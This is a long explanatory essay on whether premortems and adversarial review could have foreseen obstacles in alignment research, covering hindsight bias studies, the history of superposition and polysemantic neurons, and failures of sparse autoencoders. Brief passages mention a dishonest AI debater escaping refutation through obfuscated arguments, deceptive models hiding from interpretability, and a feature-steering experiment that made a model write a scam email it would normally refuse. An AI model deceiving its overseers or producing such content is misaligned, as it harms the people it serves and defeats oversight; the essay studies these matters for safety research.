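# Could premortems and adversarial review of research plans have anticipated the obstacles that alignment research met?

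## What it means to foresee an obstacle in a research plan

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Groups in the field often write research plans that state a goal, the steps towards it and, explicitly or implicitly, the assumptions those steps depend on. Several of these plans grew longer because the groups met a subproblem, meaning a problem they had to solve for the plan to succeed but had left out of it or treated as minor. Could the groups have found these subproblems from what they knew when they wrote the plans, and would exercises designed to find faults in plans have helped?

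Most of the evidence comes from three cases. Researchers who hoped to understand neural networks one neuron at a time ran into superposition, in which a network stores concepts by spreading them across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for undoing superposition, then worked less well than their users had hoped. Researchers who wanted a human to judge debates between two AI systems found that a dishonest debater could escape refutation with an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

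### The technical terms

A neural network is a program that computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The activations of one layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the presence of a wheel in a picture. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in that space, so that the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

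If each feature had its own neuron, one could interpret a network by examining its neurons one by one. Such a neuron is called monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, so an observer cannot tell from a high activation which of them is present.

Superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, is one way polysemantic neurons can arise. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features need directions that are not quite perpendicular, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. In a simple case, two neurons represent three features, with directions spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative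 values to zero. If two features are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present and equally strong, they cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only while few features are active at once. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which reduces the interference.

A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It approximates each list of activations **x** as a sum *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ, where the directions **d** come from a learned set that is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many non-zero coefficients *f*, so most coefficients end up at zero. Researchers hope that each remaining direction stands for one feature that a person can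 name. The method belongs to dictionary learning, an older family of methods that learn a set of directions and build each data point from only a few of them.

AI debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Its proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the honest side should win when both argue well. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false claim whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both know that one exists. The honest debater is then right but cannot show the judge which step is wrong.

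### Ways of looking for trouble in advance

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons, whereas in an ordinary critique people ask what might go wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons alone. The leader then collects one reason from each person in turn, starting with the project manager, until the lists run out. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

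One of Klein's cases concerned software for planners of military air campaigns. A man who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. This is a single anecdote from an advocate of the method, and only controlled experiments can measure how well premortems work in general. But it shows that members of a team can know about an obstacle and its remedy without either appearing in the plan.

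Red-teaming a plan means assigning people to look for ways it could fail, either before or while the team carries it out. They may come from inside or outside the team. A builder-breaker exercise is a structured form of red-teaming in which one side proposes a method, the other describes a case where it fails, and the first side repairs it. The two alternate until one runs out of ideas. A toy model is a small system that researchers build to show one phenomenon under known conditions. The two-neuron case above is nearly a toy model already, and a short program that trains such a network could show whether training ever produces the arrangement.

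### Five meanings of "foreseeable"

Someone who says that an obstacle was foreseeable may mean any of the following.

1. The ingredients were in print. Published work contained the facts from which a reader could have worked out the obstacle, whether or not anyone did.
2. Someone named the obstacle, as a difficulty for this plan or for plans of its kind.
3. Someone ranked it as a main risk, above the other difficulties that competed for the same attention.
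4. Someone estimated how long it would take to solve.
5. The group changed the plan because of it, by adding a step, reordering the work or giving up a goal.

The first claim is the easiest to establish and the least informative. The literature of mathematics, statistics and neuroscience is so large that it contains the elements of almost any technical difficulty, and the geometry behind superposition was known before the plans that superposition delayed were written. A sentence in a dated document is enough to establish the second claim. The third requires a ranking of risks, or at least evidence of how much space and effort the writer gave to one risk compared with the rest. The fourth requires an estimate in months or staff, and the fifth requires two versions of a plan and a reason for the difference between them. A later claim on the list doesn't always imply the earlier ones, since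 a group can change its plan because of a vague worry that nobody ranked or quantified.

Suppose a medical research group plans a two-year study of how often a drug causes a rash, using handwritten records from six hospitals. The group writes in its plan that abbreviations differ between hospitals and will need cleaning up, and it schedules two weeks for this. It then finds that the same three letters mean different things on different wards, that the meanings changed over the years, and that only retired nurses can sort them out. The cleaning takes fourteen months. The plan passes the second test because it mentions the obstacle, but it fails the fourth because the cleaning took about thirty times as long as scheduled. Someone could later quote the note about abbreviations to show that the group had been warned, or the schedule to show that the delay surprised everybody.

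For a plan of this kind, the fourth test often matters most in practice. The group would not have changed the study for two weeks of cleaning, but if it had expected fourteen months, it might have started with one hospital or chosen another drug. A review that lists risks without estimating their size can therefore be accurate and still not help the planners.

### Why looking back misleads

Anyone who applies these tests to an old plan already knows how it turned out, and so is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, later reprinted in a medical journal (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read the passage without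 an ending and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage, each with an added sentence that presented a different one of these outcomes as what had happened, though three of the four were false.

| Outcome | Probability from readers without an ending | Probability from readers told of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
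| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each of these groups had only 20 people, but Fischhoff ran six such tests, using two stories from history and two from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told roughly doubled the odds people gave the outcome, and the effect was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

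Fischhoff conceded that a higher estimate can be justified, because an outcome can teach a reader something about the forces at work. In his second experiment, he therefore gave 80 students passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, nearly as much as when readers had not been asked to ignore the ending. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an ending credited the other students with more foresight, guessing 8.7 points higher for the reported outcome than those who had not read one.

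Fischhoff also asked readers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage had mattered to the outcome. The same remark, that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, scored 4.28 among readers who were given no ending, 5.78 among those told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurka victory. A warning in the ninth paragraph of an old paper can likewise seem more important once it has come true, and a reader will then be inclined to say that the paper's author ranked the risk highly when the author only mentioned it.

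In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Determining Liability in Hindsight*, participants judged whether a town should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged beforehand found the flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who judged after the flood called the decision not to pay negligent, and a procedure intended to reduce hindsight bias made no significant difference. The nearest evidence about research is a thesis, Bradon's *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, which found that information about the outcome swayed judgements of a design's quality more than any other factor.

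In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff studied people's tendency to say, after hearing a study's result, that it was predictable all along. Participants read how an experiment worked. One group then learned its result, while the other considered the same result as a possibility. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), the people who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated. When Slovic and Fischhoff had them explain how the opposite result could have occurred, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

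In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) reran the first of the 1977 experiments with 608 people. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, gives an average effect of *d* = 0.40. This means the groups differed by four tenths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. The effect is moderate, so many people who knew the result must still have found it more surprising than many who did not.

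The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the atlas entry for the 1975 paper, lists one successful replication and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) concluded in *Hindsight Bias* that the experiment replicates poorly. Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments on research results, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, and found little bias in either. Their groups had only around 40 or 50 people, and reliably detecting an effect of 0.40 takes about a hundred per group. All their participants also had to explain an alternative result before giving their ratings. The researchers suspect that this removed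 the bias, but they had no group that skipped the explanation to test it.

On balance the bias looks real, though its size in any given setting is uncertain. Someone judging old research plans is better off assuming it is present, since the precautions require little more than some extra reading.

### Rules for dated evidence

Fischhoff's later essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* reports that warning people about hindsight bias does little to protect them from it, and that arguing against the inevitability of what happened works better. Even this seemed inadequate to him, so he also advised going back to records of the original uncertainty, such as transcripts of what had reached the Pearl Harbor command before the attack. He mentions the biographer Douglas Freeman, who tried not to know about later events while he worked on any given period of Robert E. Lee's life. Nobody who studies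 superposition today can avoid knowing what came later, but documents from the time can partly show how things looked without that knowledge.

The first rule is to count only dated texts. A paper, forum post or archived draft is evidence of foresight if it was written before the obstacle became known, and a reviewer has to read all of it, including the worries that came to nothing. This rule misses doubts that people voiced only in conversation. If the team in Klein's story had skipped its premortem, there would be no record of the worry about the slow algorithm. Somebody may also have thought of a warning that no dated text contains.

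Predictions made before the result are also better evidence than recollections made after it, even those of honest, well-placed people. Early in 1972, before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events on the trips were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. Participants overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and understated those they had given to events they believed had not. A researcher who says today that the trouble with debate was obvious to everyone from the start may be misremembering in the same way. Forecasts collected before an experiment avoid this problem, but few research plans have come with any.

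The last rule is to count false alarms along with hits. A false alarm is an obstacle that a review predicted but that did not appear or did not matter. Fischhoff notes in his essay that people testing for a pattern attend mostly to cases where the sign and the event occurred together, as when rain follows cloud-seeding, and neglect the other combinations. In reviews of plans, the neglected combinations are false alarms, obstacles that nobody predicted, and difficulties that nobody predicted and that never arose. A critic who names forty obstacles and is right about two is much less useful to the planners than one who names four and is right about two, yet someone who starts from the two real obstacles and looks for who predicted them will credit both critics equally. A whole field of critics presents the same problem, because if enough of them write, nearly every obstacle will have been named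 by at least one of them.

A good warning can look like a false alarm if a group changes its plan in response and the obstacle then never appears. So before counting a warning as false, one has to check whether anybody acted on it.

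## What was known about superposition before interpretability plans ran into it

Superposition slowed interpretability research, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Documents from 2017 to 2022 show that the people who planned this work knew early on that some neurons had several meanings. Their views varied on how much trouble this would cause and what would make it go away.

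### What Olah and Hubinger wrote about neurons

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and his co-authors described a way to find out what a neuron responds to by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step until the neuron's activation is high. They applied it to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and generated several dissimilar images that all excited the same neuron. For some neurons, the images were variations on one idea, such as different kinds of ball. But one neuron was polysemantic, responding to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. They concluded that neurons were "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Combinations of neurons might do better, but they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful ones, or whether any existed.

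The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described Olah's later thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. By then Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. He hoped to translate a whole network into code that people could read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, with enough work to "just actually inspect every single neuron". The post doesn't mention polysemantic neurons, but it does suggest that moderately powerful networks use confused concepts because they lack the capacity to express the ones they need. Olah had found GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, easier to interpret than the less powerful AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer as models improved, up to roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, he expected them to stay clear but become alien.

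In the comments under evhub's post, Olah called it a pretty accurate description of his views. He also listed the kinds of models that people had told him his approach would fail on, including language models and very large models, and accepted that the work might stall there. But he recalled that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on vision models. About a year later, another commenter, Daniel Filan, came closer to describing the actual obstacle. He wrote that even if a system uses concepts that people find easy, people may struggle to recover them at the level they can inspect, as neuroscientists struggle to read human concepts off the brain's wiring. He didn't expect manual inspection of neurons and weights to scale.

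In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* to study circuits, which are small sets of features and the weights that connect them. Their first claim was that features correspond to directions, though they often found it most helpful to talk about individual neurons. They warned against an overly rosy picture and returned to the neuron from 2017, now described as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called polysemantic neurons like this one "a major challenge for the circuits agenda". If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them separately. The team hoped either to "unfold" a network into one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons, but they didn't describe how to do either.

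"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offered an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and called it superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that detected cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network had no such neuron and spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

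Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, from June 2022, comes closest to an ordinary research plan. He laid out eight levels of interpretability and the dependencies between them, up to training the deception out of a model that tries to hide it. He thought everything else depended on the lowest level, understanding most of the important parts of an existing network, which he called a monumental undertaking. But he saw no obstacles "other than scale" beyond those that existing circuits research already faced, and he thought more researchers using current techniques could be enough, at least for a few very important models.

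Read strictly, that sentence does not rule out polysemantic neurons, which already affected existing research. But if they limited that research as badly as Olah and colleagues had written two years earlier, more people using the same techniques would have met the same limit. Hubinger's post never mentions polysemantic neurons or superposition, although he thanked Olah, among others, for comments.

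None of these writers claimed that neurons were monosemantic. People kept assuming it in practice because neurons were the parts they knew how to examine.

### Older work that pointed towards superposition

Neural-network researchers had asked for decades how a group of neurons could jointly encode something. Geoffrey Hinton and others developed the idea of a distributed representation in the 1980s, and Paul Smolensky treated such representations mathematically in 1990. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the phrase has covered two different ideas. To represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours, a network needs sixteen neurons if it uses one per object, and eight if it uses four for shapes and four for colours. It needs only four if it uses a binary code, since 2⁴ = 16, but that code becomes ambiguous if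 two objects appear at once.

Only the binary code resembles superposition, because it represents more items than there are neurons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some influential early writers were mainly thinking of separating shape from colour. A reader of this literature could therefore have learned that a single neuron need not mean anything by itself, but would have found it harder to learn that networks would represent more features than they have neurons.

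In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field described sparse coding, the neuroscientists' name for dictionary learning, with an overcomplete set, which has more directions than dimensions. The mathematics is nearly the same as that of superposition. But as Elhage and colleagues note, neuroscientists usually treated the neurons as the sparse code for a dense input. In a network with superposition, the activations are the dense data and the sparse features are hidden in them, so an interpretability researcher had to reverse the usual application of the theory to foresee the problem.

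Compressed sensing, which David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao established around 2006, is the study of when a long list of numbers can be recovered from a shorter list of measurements. If the long list has *n* entries, of which at most *k* are non-zero, recovery takes at least some constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*) measurements. For 100,000 entries with 50 non-zero, *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 380, using natural logarithms. So a few hundred or a few thousand numbers can hold 100,000 possible features, provided that very few are present at a time. The theory doesn't establish whether a trained network would do this on its own. It also allows any recovery algorithm, whereas a network layer has only a linear step and a simple non-linear one.

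In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the first direct challenge to the idea that single neurons carry meaning, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The usual way to interpret a neuron was to collect the images that activate it most and see what they have in common. They did the same for random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons. With handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction could share a feature such as a round stroke at the bottom, just as the top images for a single neuron could. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual neurons.

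The evidence was thin because the researchers judged by eye whether a row of images had something in common, and people tend to see similarities even in unrelated images. The conclusion also doesn't imply superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Features could lie along directions unrelated to the neurons even if there were exactly as many features as dimensions.

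Arora and colleagues came much closer in January 2016 with *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, and they found that its embedding was roughly a weighted sum of one vector for each sense. They wrote that the senses "reside in linear superposition" within the embedding.

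Arora and colleagues used sparse coding with an overcomplete set of directions to separate a word's senses, as *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) explains. The clothing senses of "tie" and "bow" should then lie near one direction for clothing. They reported that the result captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker.

This work on word embeddings described the same structure, under the same name and with the same mathematical remedy, four years before *Zoom In*. Elhage and colleagues call it the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. It made no claim about the hidden layers of a deep network, where neurons are natural candidates for features, unlike the individual coordinates of a word embedding, which nobody expects to mean anything.

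A month later, Nguyen and colleagues reported in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) that neurons in the later hidden layers of an image network responded to mixtures of different things. When they searched for images that strongly activated one of these neurons, they kept getting the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the search started. They offered no explanation and took the results as a sign of how little anyone knew about what hidden neurons do.

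The circuits team had access to most of this knowledge and did not miss superposition. Gabriel Goh, a member of the team, had earlier extended Arora's idea to other kinds of embedding. Olah and colleagues thank Olshausen and Szegedy in their acknowledgements, and they had presented their ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience.

### How many nearly perpendicular directions there are

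In a note, Olah and colleagues pointed out that the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. They gave no figures, but readers can work them out with a short calculation.

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions measures their overlap. It averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√*d*. The chance that it differs from zero by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−*d*ε²/2). A set of *N* random directions has fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is at most *N*² exp(−*d*ε²/2). This expected number is below one as long as *N* is no greater than exp(*d*ε²/4), so some set of *N* directions must have no such pairs.

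For 4,096 dimensions, a width found in some language models, and a limit of 0.1, the exponent is 4,096 × 0.01 / 4 = 10.24. That allows about 28,000 directions, or nearly seven per dimension, though the count depends heavily on both the width and the limit.

| Dimensions | Overlaps below 0.1 | Overlaps below 0.2 | Overlaps below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4 | 170 | 100,000 |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |

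The numbers in the table are guaranteed minimums, and some are far too low. In 512 dimensions there are always 512 perpendicular directions, so the 4 in the table is not a useful estimate. Even for 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, a more exact calculation gives about four times as many random directions as the formula.

The astronomical entries are also misleading because small overlaps add up. If *k* features are active at strength 1 in *d* dimensions and a network reads along the direction of an absent feature, positive and negative interference partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √(*k*/*d*). In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.1 with 40 active features and 0.31 with 400. If there are 28,000 features and the network discards readings below 0.5, it will falsely detect a feature on fewer than one input in a hundred with 40 active, but about 1,500 features per input with 400 active.

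How often features are active limits how many a model can represent, and this limit is much lower than the number of available directions. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing to show that if each feature is active with a fixed probability *p*, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The limit is 1/(*p* ln(1/*p*)) features per dimension, multiplied by a constant that the theory doesn't specify. Leaving out that constant, the limit is about 4 features per dimension if each is active 10% of the time, 22 at 1% and 145 at 0.1%.

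None of this shows that trained networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent features. A purely linear network, which can't discard the interference between features, keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. Even a non-linear network gains from superposition only if its features are rare enough, and in 2020 nobody knew how many features a real network had or how rarely they occurred. The car circuit was suggestive, but it was one example. In 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that used superposition, they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration.

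### Reasons for doubt in 2020

Someone who reviewed the circuits plan in 2020 would also have found good evidence for studying single neurons. The best of it came from network dissection, which compares the regions of an image where a neuron is active with the regions that people have labelled as, say, a lamp or a wheel. Network dissection scores how much these regions overlap, whereas Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye.

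*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) used this score to test whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions. If all directions are equally meaningful, rotating the whole representation at random should leave the amount of interpretable structure unchanged. When the researchers rotated AlexNet's learned representation, the amount fell significantly. For most concepts, the best single neuron also beat the best detector they could find after the rotation. A year later, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cited the advantage of neurons over random directions as an established finding. By September 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* had reported many interpretable neurons in state-of-the-art models. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors also reported that,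 in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons.

These were sound reasons to keep looking at neurons, but they provided little evidence about superposition. A rotation test compares neurons with random directions, but the comparison that matters is with the best directions. If a layer holds thousands of features in superposition, a random direction will mix a great many of them, while a polysemantic neuron may mix only a handful. The neuron then does better than the random direction in the test, even though it isn't a feature. A careful reviewer could have pointed this out in 2017, though I suspect most would have taken the result as encouragement.

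Polysemantic neurons might also have had causes other than superposition. A later forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes the two phenomena. One possible cause was the shortage of capacity described in Hubinger's 2019 post, and if that was correct, larger networks would need no remedy. Another was that the features lay at an angle to the neurons without outnumbering the dimensions. Every neuron would then look polysemantic, but a suitable rotation would recover the features.

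Olah and colleagues also considered whether a network processes cars and dogs through the same machinery and can't easily separate them. They argued against this using the car circuit, where the network already had a pure car neuron and then mixed the car feature with others. Some neurons may also only look polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which are two cases of the same concept.

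These explanations imply very different amounts of work. If the problem is a shortage of capacity, researchers can wait for larger models, and if features are tilted, they need to find one good rotation. Under superposition, they have to find many more directions than there are neurons, without knowing how many. This helps explain why none of the four documents estimates the work involved, though a rough estimate that assumed superposition would have been possible. For instance, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. By the arithmetic in *Zoom In*, that makes about 13 possible connections per weight. The examples in *Zoom In* came from image networks, where many neurons are clean. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models, so the difficulty grew when the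 field moved from images to text.

The superposition hypothesis has firmer support in small networks than in large ones. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic toy-model results, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Researchers choose the features in a toy model and can count them, but nobody has an independent list of a large model's features to check against. In 2025 and 2026 it is therefore still safest to treat superposition as a working hypothesis that fits the behaviour of polysemantic neurons well. Polysemantic neurons certainly exist, and they obstruct any plan to interpret a network neuron by neuron, whatever the explanation for them.

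### How far the obstacle was foreseeable

The findings needed to anticipate superposition were in print by 2016. Arora and colleagues had shown that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for each meaning, and that sparse coding can recover them. Nguyen and colleagues had described neurons that respond to several different types of image. The date could be moved back to 2006 or 1997 only by assuming that a reader would have taken several steps that nobody is known to have taken at the time.

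Olah's team also named superposition as an obstacle in the essay that launched the circuits programme. This is unusually strong evidence that the problem was foreseeable, because the researchers gave the warning themselves and published it at the time. Oddly, Hubinger left superposition out of his 2022 plan, though he pointed readers to the circuits work as the model for its lowest level.

It is less clear whether anyone ranked it as a main risk. The essay called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge" that was "significantly limiting" the team's ability to reason about networks, but it also reported that the typical neuron, or sometimes another direction, is understandable. It didn't weigh polysemantic neurons against other threats to the programme, such as the sheer size of networks or the move to language, so readers who already know about superposition are likely to give the warning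 too much credit. Hubinger did rank his difficulties, putting deceptive models at the top and scale at the bottom level, with nothing about the meaning of neurons in between.

No one estimated how long the problem would take to solve. *Zoom In* expresses hope for a solution and mentions two routes, unfolding a network and training a cleaner one, but either could have taken anywhere from a month to a decade.

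Olah's team had defined features as directions from the start, so their programme could continue even if single neurons didn't correspond to single features. But they added no step for finding those directions. By September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, were treating superposition as a fundamental problem for anyone who wants access to a network's features. Researchers could have tried sparse coding earlier, since it had worked on word embeddings since 2016. If someone had estimated in 2020 that the problem would take several years, that would have been a good reason to run that trial first.

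## Which failures of sparse autoencoders older research had already described

Olah's team, by then at Anthropic, spent a long time on one of the two routes in *Zoom In*, trying to train networks without polysemantic neurons, but gave it up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a network with a single neuron. In the example, four kinds of text are equally common and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the network predicts the right word for that kind and guesses among three words for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though the network has no superposition.

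The remaining route was to unfold an existing network, and researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do it. Between 2023 and 2025 they found half a dozen faults in SAEs. Most of these closely resemble problems that research in statistics and signal processing had already described in the previous twenty-five years.

### How the method works

Researchers run text through a trained network, which they leave unchanged, and record its activations at one place. For each token (a word or piece of a word), this gives a list **x** of *d* numbers. The SAE then processes **x** in three steps.

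1. The encoder multiplies **x** by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset to each result and replaces negative results with zero. In symbols, **f** = ReLU(*W***x** + **b**), where ReLU stands for that replacement.
2. The result **f** is the sparse code, with one entry for each of the SAE's *m* units.
3. The decoder multiplies each entry by its unit's direction and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction **x̂**.

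Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to reduce the loss

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + … + |*f*ₘ|).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the total size of the entries in the code. Researchers would rather penalise the number of non-zero entries, but that number changes in jumps, which leaves training no gradient to follow, so they usually substitute the L1 penalty. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The SAE could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every entry and lengthening every direction to match. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

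The loss of a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units, but it doesn't measure whether a person can name what those units represent. Researchers hoped that sparse reconstruction would also produce nameable units, and several of the later faults come from the difference between these two goals.

### What the first papers hoped for and found

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe the text that activates each unit they scored, then predict from that description alone how active the unit would be on new text. The unit's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE units scored far higher than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in deeper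 layers and nearly disappeared by the last. Even so, the researchers concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models. They hoped it might lead to "enumerative safety", which means checking a complete list of a model's features to rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception.

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with only one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion sets of activations. One of the researchers rated units and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. On a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, the median neuron scored 0 and the median SAE unit scored 12. The team hoped to monitor networks for particular features and to change behaviour by turning features up or down. They thought much of the remaining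 work would now be "a difficult engineering and scaling problem".

They were soon proved right to be hopeful about scaling. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs with up to 34 million units for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the team set a unit for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. The critic Stephen Casper had published predictions about this work shortly before it appeared.

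Templeton and colleagues also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computation than training the model had. They could not tell whether they were optimising the right thing, because nobody had a true list of features to compare theirs with.

### Shrunken activations

The L1 penalty makes every active feature look weaker than it is. Take a single unit whose direction has length 1, and suppose the feature is present at strength 3. With a penalty of 0.5, and with the customary factor of ½ on the error, the best value of *f* minimises

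½(3 − *f*)² + 0.5*f*.

The slope of this expression is *f* − 3 + 0.5, which is zero at *f* = 2.5. The loss is 1.5 at the true value of 3 and 0.125 + 1.25 = 1.375 at the shrunken value, so an SAE that output the true value would have a higher loss. The penalty lowers every active value by 0.5, so a feature at strength 1 comes out at 0.5, and one at 0.4 comes out at zero. (The SAE papers leave out the ½, which halves the shrinkage.) More training data can't fix this, because the loss is lowest at a value below the true one.

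Statisticians already knew that the L1 penalty used to train many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) causes shrinkage, because the lasso, a form of regression, uses the same penalty. Robert Tibshirani, who invented the lasso, put the word "shrinkage" in the title of his 1996 paper. In 2001 Jianqing Fan and Runze Li criticised the L1 penalty for biasing large coefficients and proposed one that levels off as a coefficient grows. In 2006 Hui Zou suggested weighting the L1 penalty to penalise large coefficients less. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey described the same fault in SAEs in early 2024, and by May of that year Templeton and colleagues were calling it "well known" and a significant harm to performance.

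The repairs came quickly once people looked for them. Gated SAEs, from April 2024, use one calculation to determine which units are active and another to determine how strongly. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries, which directly controls the number of active units (*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, 2026). JumpReLU SAEs set entries below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged. Templeton's team instead tried a penalty that flattens out much as Fan and Li's does. It improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

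### An encoder with only one pass

The encoder has to find the sparse code in a single step, and no single step can be right for every input. Suppose two neurons represent three features 120 degrees apart. One step can give the correct code, (1, 0, 0), when one feature is active, but the same weights then give (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0) when two are active. Doubling the weights would correct the second code but make the first one wrong, and no choice of weights and offsets gets every one-feature and two-feature case right.

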